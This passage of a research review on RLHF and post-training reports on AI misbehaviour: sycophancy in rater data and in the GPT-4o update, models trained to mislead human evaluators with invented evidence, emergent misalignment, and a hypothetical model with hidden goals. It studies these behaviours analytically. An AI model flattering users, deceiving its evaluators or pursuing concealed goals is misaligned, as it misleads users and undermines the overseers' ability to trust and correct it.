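| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only weakly preferred agreement, and much of that preference came from cases where agreeing was right. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters clearly favored answers that validated invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had conjectured that the bias is strongest when the person judging the answers also wrote the prompt, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. The table fits that conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their topics and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any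 models on this data, so they could not show how much training would magnify these weak preferences.

AI raters may favor flattery more than people do. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with 20 such sets of instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values and 37.9% with neutral ones. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

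Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages of exp(r/β). In the example above, this is 0.1, which cancels the reward for agreeing. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

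### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

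OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect without any training. Placing a short profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

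The new version had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model. Users' approval, which had helped to make the model sycophantic, also made the problem harder to notice before the release.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so the thumbs-up data is a likely but unproven contributor. If the account is right, the main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, so feedback training can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on what it rewards. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to refine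 its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Convincing but wrong answers

If raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, training may reward answers that only look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers were given a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run tests on it. Each group evaluated answers to 250 questions from models before and after PPO, without knowing which model an answer came from.

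The reading model was trained with two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The reward for programs depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
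| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed all the students' own tests despite being wrong.

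Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. The reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained was given so little of each passage that in about 86% to 88% of cases it lacked the information needed to answer. It could hardly learn to be correct, and could raise its reward only by being more persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

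Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They reran only one of the three settings. They also did not repeat the human evaluations, so the new model's remaining wrong answers might still be more convincing than before.

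The original error rates are thus weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would try to give the reward model the material it needs. They are better evidence of what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, which may also be the case when raters judge work they can't check. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

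## Does the feedback stage teach new abilities or select existing ones?

According to the selection view, a base model can already produce the answers people want, and post-training makes them its usual answers. The opposing view is that post-training also gives the model abilities it lacked. The formula for ideal feedback training doesn't settle the question, because it only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, and those include every possible answer. The answer depends on how often the base model produces a good answer and whether training can reach answers that it almost never produces.

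### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n answers a judge rates highest, shows how much selection can achieve without changing the model. If each answer has a probability p of being good and the judge is perfect, the chance of ending up with a good one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of answers are good, the best of 16 is good 56% of the time and the best of 64 is good 96% of the time. If only 0.1% are good, the best of 16 is good just 1.6% of the time. Feedback training can build the same selection into the model's parameters. With a right-or-wrong reward, a β of 0.31 and the same 5% starting rate, 56% of the ideal model's answers would also be good, and the user would need only one answer and no judge.

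Olmo 3's results on GSM8K are similar. On the first attempt, the base model was right far less often than the finished Think model. But with 16 attempts, every model Karouzos and colleagues tested, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. They conclude that the models differ in reliability rather than ability. The base model had already trained on worked reasoning from other models, though, so some of its ability may not have come from ordinary text.

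### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of the selection view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align the model.

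"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest, in the even tone of an assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

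These results show that 1,000 examples can turn a strong base model into a passable assistant. They are weaker evidence about RLHF, because the competing assistants were built on different base models. LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 because of better pretraining, better examples or both. People's preferences are also a poor measure of ability if an answer in the right style can win without being correct.

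### Comparing models token by token

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had a chat model write an answer, always taking its most likely token (*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, 2023). At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token.

Across 1,000 requests, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model ranked the token chosen by the chat model first 77.7% of the time, and second or third another 14.5%. The remaining 7.8% are "shifted tokens", which the base model would be unlikely to choose. Elsewhere, the paper puts the shifted share at 5% to 7% for three pairs of models, including this one.

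Most shifted tokens concerned style or safety. They included "Hello", "Thank" and "However", the "1" that begins a numbered list, and refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". The facts mostly came from tokens that the base model also ranked first. In an answer about a dog breed, these included the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. Shifts were most common near the start of an answer, which fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that a short assistant-style opening narrows what a base model writes next.

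The method makes the two models look more alike than they would if each wrote its own answer, because the base model always continues the chat model's text rather than its own. At a shift rate of 7.8%, a 200-token answer contains about 16 shifted tokens, and any of them could change the rest of the answer. Counting tokens also gives a changed "Hello" the same weight as a changed step in a proof.

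*Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis with larger models and found that base and chat models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. This fits the selection view, since the base model assigns substantial probability to several continuations in those places. But in two of the three pairs that Lin and colleagues compared, the chat model had been trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Those pairs showed similarly few shifted tokens, so their analysis can't isolate the effect of human feedback. On reasoning tasks, *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning. Many of the tokens that supervised fine-tuning shifted concerned content and presentation rather than reasoning.

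### Drawing assistant answers from a base model

If a base model already has an assistant's abilities, the right prompt should bring them out. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general instructions and three example answers. The examples are friendly and organized, and one is a refusal of a harmful request. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

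| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the weakest base model and put the other two ahead of their chat versions. The researchers had modeled the examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which also graded the responses. The researchers still recommend further training for tasks such as programming and mathematics.

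Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether a base model could give the same answers as a chat model, not just equally good ones. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. With the best prompts, the Llama 2 base model's answers to open-ended questions scored 0.33 against the chat model's, compared with 0.34 for two answers from the chat model.

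This comparison supports selection less strongly than it seems to. The best prompts included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, so the base model had to supply the wording but not much of the content. The base model's score also comes from the closest of five answers, while the chat model's 0.34 is an average over pairs. Another finding from the same study supports selection better. When a base model's answer contained information missing from the chat model's, the base model's answer was usually poor. The chat model's longer answers often combined useful points that the base model gave only across several attempts.

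Other tests of the URIAL prompt were less favorable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which an AI judge scores the answers to a request and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10. The researchers also had access to the base version of GPT-4.

| Model | Base with URIAL: request | Chat: request | Base with URIAL: follow-up | Chat: follow-up |
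|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base models did worse than the chat models on nearly every first request, and much worse on follow-ups. The gap on follow-ups was partly due to the prompt, which contained no follow-up questions. Adding follow-up questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on them from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still below the chat model's 7.73. More examples of single exchanges helped at first, but scores leveled off after 10 to 30.

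The examples conveyed more than style. When the researchers paired each question in the prompt with the answer to a different one, Mistral 7B's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below its score with no examples. Some of URIAL's apparent benefit came from the decoding settings, since the same base model scored about 6.5 without any examples when the temperature was 0 and repetition was penalized.

Prompting can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might work. The results do show that a few examples in the prompt can't replace post-training for the strongest models.

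### Gains that keep growing with more data

If post-training teaches only style, its benefits should level off quickly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of tasks such as mathematics, programming and questions that take several steps. Accuracy followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b),

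where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.58.

When the researchers also sorted the mistakes by type, they found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. In another test, they trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The general model got 14.7% of the GSM8K problems right and the mathematics model got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the general model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics model's in 0.24%. This is a strong reason not to judge the hypothesis by preferences alone.

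The power law is evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough. It doesn't refute the idea that fine-tuning selects existing abilities, because the researchers did not check how often the base models could solve the same problems in many attempts. Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems may have taught the models new methods, or it may have made them more reliable at using methods they already knew. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, not human feedback.

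### Measuring how much information post-training adds

People on both sides of this debate use "knowledge" and "ability" loosely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T using model θ.

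The program's length includes any prompt, compressed training examples or extra parameters for the model, but not the model itself or standard software. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, short programs can score highly on many tasks that would require very long programs without it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

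Some of the programs were very short. One, at 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), raised the GSM8K score of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model to 72.2%. Before any adaptation, none of the base models tested scored above 29.6%. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

This explains how the earlier findings can both be right, since a little information is enough to get most of the available performance, but the rest can take far more. The researchers don't say how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial, so their definition offers a way to measure the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

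They also compared Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model at different stages. With random parameters, it never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, because the model already performed close to its best. This suggests that pretraining made a high score possible and that post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. But post-training had included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the effect.

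A similar calculation suggests that human rankings can add little information. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one such ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. The rankings for all 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model therefore carried at most about 77 kilobytes. That is enough to convey detailed preferences but not a large body of new facts, although the prompts and the contractors' example answers added more information.

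### How many parameters change

Researchers have also looked for signs of selection inside the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the parameters of published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters effectively unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

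The changed parameters were spread across almost all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated the training and let only those parameters change, they got nearly the same model, with test scores at least as high. They think so few parameters changed mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway. The KL penalty had little effect on how many changed.

Later counts support the contrast but make the exact numbers less certain. Bfloat16, the usual number format for these models, has finer steps for small numbers than for large ones, so a single cutoff for "unchanged" can miss changes to small parameters. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounted for this and found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that more parameters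 change as reinforcement learning continues.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes much of the pattern to rounding. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of parameters received a signal to change, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. A parameter has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. For a parameter of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step is about 0.000003, so the change would take around 26 steps in the same direction. The paper cites a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that the pattern disappears when training uses full-precision numbers throughout.

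So these counts mainly show that reinforcement learning moves parameters by small amounts. The selection view would predict small changes, but they are weak evidence for it, because small changes across billions of parameters can greatly affect what the model writes. The number of changed parameters doesn't measure how much a model learned either. In one case that Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe, a full fine-tuning dataset held only about 1% as many bits as the model had parameters.

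### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence inside the network

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined what the parameters do. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers for every token in the text, called the token's internal representation. To find where a model stores a fact, the researchers gave it a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied the representation of one token in one layer from the true statement into the false one. If the model became more likely to call the false statement true, that token and layer mattered for the fact.

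The important locations were almost identical in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying representations from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. So post-training kept the old representations usable while adding new ones.

The researchers computed a truth direction by subtracting the model's average representation of false statements from that of true ones, and a refusal direction by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The truth direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the base model's version could also change how the post-trained model judged statements. The refusal direction was different, and the base model's version had little effect in the post-trained model, although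 the post-trained model's version worked in the base model.

Refusal is the clearest case here of post-training building something new, though even the base model could respond to the new direction. The study did not establish why confidence changes. One possible explanation was a set of "entropy neurons", which control how spread out the next-token probabilities are, but these were similar in the base and post-trained models.

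The tests use short, simple statements and models of at most 9 billion parameters, and several of the post-trained models had received both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Du and colleagues cite a result more specific to preference training. In a 2024 study of DPO and toxic language, Lee and others found that the model kept the components that promote toxic text and learned to bypass them.

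### When reinforcement learning can't find the answer

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model happens to write. In controlled experiments from August 2026, Clay and colleagues measured how much this limitation matters by using an all-or-nothing reward to train models to produce a film line about a box of chocolates. They first fine-tuned some of the models on the line.

| Model | Wrote the line before training | After training |
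|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the line | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model failed completely without preparation, because it never wrote the line and so never earned a reward. Starting with a few percent chance of writing the line helped more than model size did.

When the reward gave partial credit for text that resembled the line, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to nearly 50%. Partial credit also helped on a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 3.9% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for reaching any of five steps in a known solution raised it to 92.2%. Some of the successful solutions combined steps differently from the known solution.

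Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behavior that is nearly absent from the base model, which goes somewhat beyond these results. With a 3.9% success rate per attempt at the mathematics problem, a perfect judge choosing the best of 64 attempts would already find a right answer 92% of the time. A version the researchers had trained away from the right answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it learned some of the steps. The graded reward also contained information about how to solve the problem, which an ordinary check of the final answer does not. Since they trained and tested on a single problem, the result doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics in general.

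In RLHF, the reward model gives every answer a graded score, even bad ones, so training can make slightly better answers more common and then find still better ones among their variations. In principle, this could take the model a long way from its usual answers. But the score is a prediction of human approval, so training moves the model toward whatever answers the reward model scores highly.

### The dispute over reasoning

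There is a similar debate about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compares base and trained models using pass@k, which measures how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models solved more problems when k was small, but base models overtook them when k was large. On this evidence, training makes a model find its existing solutions more often without extending the range of problems it can solve.

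This can happen, for example, if a trained model always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest, while the base model has a 10% chance on each attempt at 90% of the problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model 9%. With ten attempts, the two are almost level, and with 100, the base model reaches about 90%. The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solves. Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability, since a lucky guess with bad reasoning counts as a solution.

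Experiments with random rewards also support the selection view. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards could improve Qwen models at mathematics. Such rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the models could already do. Clay and colleagues reproduced the gain when they trained a Qwen model on a narrow set of prompts, but it mostly disappeared with a broad set. An Olmo 3 model's GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32% after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Their experiments with partial credit support the opposing view, because they show that the limit depends partly on the reward, not just on the base model.

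Findings about reasoning may not carry over to human preferences. A program can confirm a correct solution that no person has thought of, so long training can build on each success and move to harder problems. A reward model is trained on people's choices and can't reliably give a high score to a good answer that its raters would have missed. Much of what raters reward, such as a clear structure, a polite tone or a direct reply, also appears in ordinary text, and a base model can already produce it. The selection view is therefore more plausible for RLHF than for long training on verifiable rewards, although most direct tests have used supervised fine-tuning or a mix of several stages.

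## Is "autocomplete" a correct description of a chat model?

People who call a chat model "autocomplete" may be making any of five claims:

- The model produces text one token at a time.
- Developers trained it only to match existing text.
- Its probabilities forecast what text comes next.
- Nothing inside it looks ahead.
- Its abilities are therefore slight.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and some of the answers differ between base and chat models:

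| Claim | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | True | True |
| Trained only to match existing text | True | True after supervised fine-tuning alone, false after preference training or reinforcement learning |
| Probabilities forecast text | Mostly true | Partly true |
| Nothing looks ahead | False, at least over short distances | False, at least over short distances |
| Slight abilities | False | False |

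Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these claims. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception but accepts that the phrase describes the mechanism. The two are compatible because a description of how a model produces text can be correct without specifying what the model has learned or can do.

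### One token at a time

Chat models, like base models, produce text one token at a time, but this restricts them less than it may seem to. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Picking tokens in turn therefore gives every answer the same chance as drawing whole answers from the same distribution. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls the two statistically equivalent. People also speak one word at a time while having some idea of how their sentences will end.

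A better argument concerns how much computation a model can do for each token. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites the view of Kambhampati and others that a system can't reason in a principled way on its own if it takes constant time per token. That does limit a model that has to answer immediately. But a model that first writes 1,000 tokens of working gets 1,000 more runs of the network, and each run can use the steps already written.

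### Training on existing text

Base models learn only by matching existing text. So does a chat model whose post-training stops at supervised fine-tuning, because that stage keeps the next-token loss and changes only the data. Fine-tuning can also take very little data. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) gives the example of FLAN, an early instruction-following model that was fine-tuned on about 250 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used in pretraining. LIMA became a passable assistant after 1,000 examples. RLHF is therefore not needed to turn a model that continues documents into one that answers questions.

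RLHF does make the claim about existing text false. Dalvi divides InstructGPT's training objective into the reward, the KL penalty and the added pretraining text. Only the pretraining text trains the model directly on next-token prediction, although the penalty arguably does so indirectly by keeping the model close to one trained that way. The reward applies to a whole answer that the model wrote, with no correct next token to match.

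Dalvi concludes that a language model is an agent whose actions are tokens, much as a chess program's actions are moves. This is a fair comparison of the training methods, but it doesn't show what the trained network computes, because very different internal mechanisms could earn the same reward.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue instead that a product gets a new function when people use it differently and its makers also develop it for that use. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when children began playing with it and the manufacturer added colors and molds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the philosophers still consider it a water displacer because its makers designed it for that and have hardly changed the formula since. Chat models resemble Play-Doh because developers have adapted them to answer questions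 and give advice.

This argument is persuasive about what a chat model is for, but it doesn't settle what the model's probabilities mean or what happens inside the network. It also doesn't depend on RLHF, since developers can give a model a new purpose through supervised fine-tuning, which still trains it on next-token prediction.

Their second argument is that next-token prediction doesn't explain how systems differ. Suppose one system answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the baseball system is bad at telling people how to whisk an egg. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just next-token" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection and so leaves out how whole organisms live, die and reproduce. The two systems' training texts could explain the difference between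 them, but that explanation relies on what each system has learned, not just on the fact that it predicts tokens. It also applies to base models as much as to chat models.

### Does a chat model predict a well-rated assistant?

A base model's probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against real text. If the model gives "participants" a probability of 8% after "The study found that", we can check how often such texts continue that way. Chat models usually do worse than base models at predicting documents, people's choices in repeated games, and the chance that an answer is correct. A defender of "autocomplete" can reply that these are the wrong tests, because a chat model still predicts text, but now predicts what a well-rated assistant would write.

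*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a base model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which text gets from the world into the training data. A prompt adds a condition, so the model predicts what would come next if those tokens had appeared. The paper's RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RLHF also adds a condition, such as "a very helpful assistant wrote this reply", and that the model is still a predictor afterward. The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that chooses whatever text gets a high reward.

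Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. If a model predicts camera images and gets a reward of 1 when a cat is in the frame and 0 otherwise, maximizing the reward amounts to conditioning on there being a cat. A reward for beauty is more ambiguous. The model could learn to predict a more beautiful world, the rater's particular tastes, or someone who wants the rater's approval. Similarly, high ratings for helpfulness fit both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". So even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have imposed.

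Hubinger and colleagues considered the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. It is more likely to hold if the result of training depends heavily on the starting point, because RLHF starts from a model that predicts. Mixing in pretraining text should also help, since the model then has to keep predicting text in general. A KL penalty should help too, because the ideal result is then a Bayesian update of the starting model. They suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of the probability that people assign to an answer having some property, so that the update corresponds to a condition people can understand.

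They also describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, a model that predicts a helpful character must contain some machinery for pursuing that character's goals, and RLHF might keep this machinery and discard the rest, since the model no longer needs to predict anything else. Second, if the starting point matters little and training favors the simplest solution, RLHF might produce an agent with a simple goal that works out what its raters want, because describing that agent may take less information than describing the right kind of helpful assistant.

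Mode collapse was their main evidence that real models differ from the ideal, but GX-Chen and colleagues later showed that the ideal model also collapses when the penalty is weak. Many developers have since dropped the penalty, which removes one reason to expect the hypothesis to hold.

### A forecast must be able to be wrong

One can describe any source of text as predicting its own output. In the same sense, a loaded die that lands on six 90% of the time predicts a six with a probability of 90%. Such a description is empty because it would fit any behavior. The claim that a chat model predicts what a well-rated assistant would write is equally empty if "what a well-rated assistant would write" just means what the model writes.

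Describing a chat model as a Bayesian update of its base model doesn't by itself show that the chat model predicts anything. Suppose the base model gives a reply a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 60%. Evidence that multiplies this reply's probability by 6 and the probability of every other reply by about 0.44 would produce that change. More generally, for any chat model that only gives answers its base model could give, one can choose rewards that make it an exact update of the base model. An agent that cared only about reward would fit this description too. So the claim that a chat model predicts something requires an independent fact about which the model's probabilities could be wrong.

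Comparing a chat model's answers with actual well-rated answers could test whether it forecasts them. If one in ten of the coffee jokes that raters like is the joke about the mugging, a forecast of well-liked jokes should give that joke 10%. A chat model that tells it every time gives an acceptable answer but forecasts badly. Kirk and colleagues' experiment with summaries came close to this test. RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike, while selecting summaries with the reward model did not, so RLHF did more than pick out the kind of answer the reward model preferred.

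Marks and colleagues tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts a coin flip, which has known odds. They wrote a user's message in which the flip decided the model's task, with heads for working out a probability with dice and tails for helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The researchers then paired five tasks the model preferred with five it tended to avoid, and tested each pair with the coin both ways round, for 50 versions in total. The chat model consistently favored the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

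The outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on which task the model prefers, so the base model made the better forecast. Marks and colleagues suggest that the chat model might be forecasting stories in which events go the assistant's way, that the network might have absorbed the assistant's preferences, or that the assistant's traits might leak into text that other characters write. Under any of these explanations, 88 to 1 is a poor estimate of how coin flips turn out. The experiment compares a base model with a fully trained one, so it doesn't show whether RLHF or another part of post-training caused the change.

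### The persona account

Marks and colleagues (2026) defend a view close to the conditioning hypothesis, which they call the *persona selection model*. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects one and refines it into what they call the Assistant. The network is like an author, and the Assistant is a character in the author's story. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Shanahan and others (2023).

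Next-token training has left habits in chat models that post-training hasn't removed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued with closing brackets and technical settings, as if the sentence came from inside a programming notebook, instead of writing a poem. Even within a chat, Claude Opus 4.5 responded with a computer program when the user's whole message was "{prompt}", a placeholder that programmers use. Researchers also found in 2023 that assistants asked to repeat one word many times can drift into text resembling their pretraining data.

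How models generalize also supports the persona account. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. On this account, the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, and someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers don't suggest that the character is malicious, and the broader change doesn't occur. This comparison supports the account well because the two sets of training data are nearly the same but imply different things about the character.

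But Marks and colleagues reject the strict view that a chat model is still purely a predictive model. The coin-flip result is one reason. Another is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a document on making anthrax, even though the text contained no user or assistant. Researchers have also found internal features that appear only after post-training, many of them involved in refusals or in responses to false information. In one study, these new features made up less than 1% of all the features.

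It is unclear how much of a chat model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism for switching characters, for instance to whichever one keeps the user engaged. Marks and colleagues don't choose between these possibilities. They expect that much more post-training could make models less like characters, although they had not noticed the character-based account becoming less useful during 2025.

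The account is also hard to refute. It explains humanlike behavior as the behavior of the simulated character, and strange errors, such as answering "No" to "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", as the network simulating that character badly. These explanations may be correct in each case, but they make the account better at explaining behavior afterward than at ruling any out in advance.

### Looking ahead

Next-token training itself rewards looking ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model can choose reliably between "a" and "an" only if it takes into account that "accountant" is likely to follow. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* makes the more general point that if a test can tell a model's longer passages from real text, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. Training that keeps lowering the loss therefore pushes the model toward passages that stay coherent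 over many tokens, although the theory doesn't describe the mechanism.

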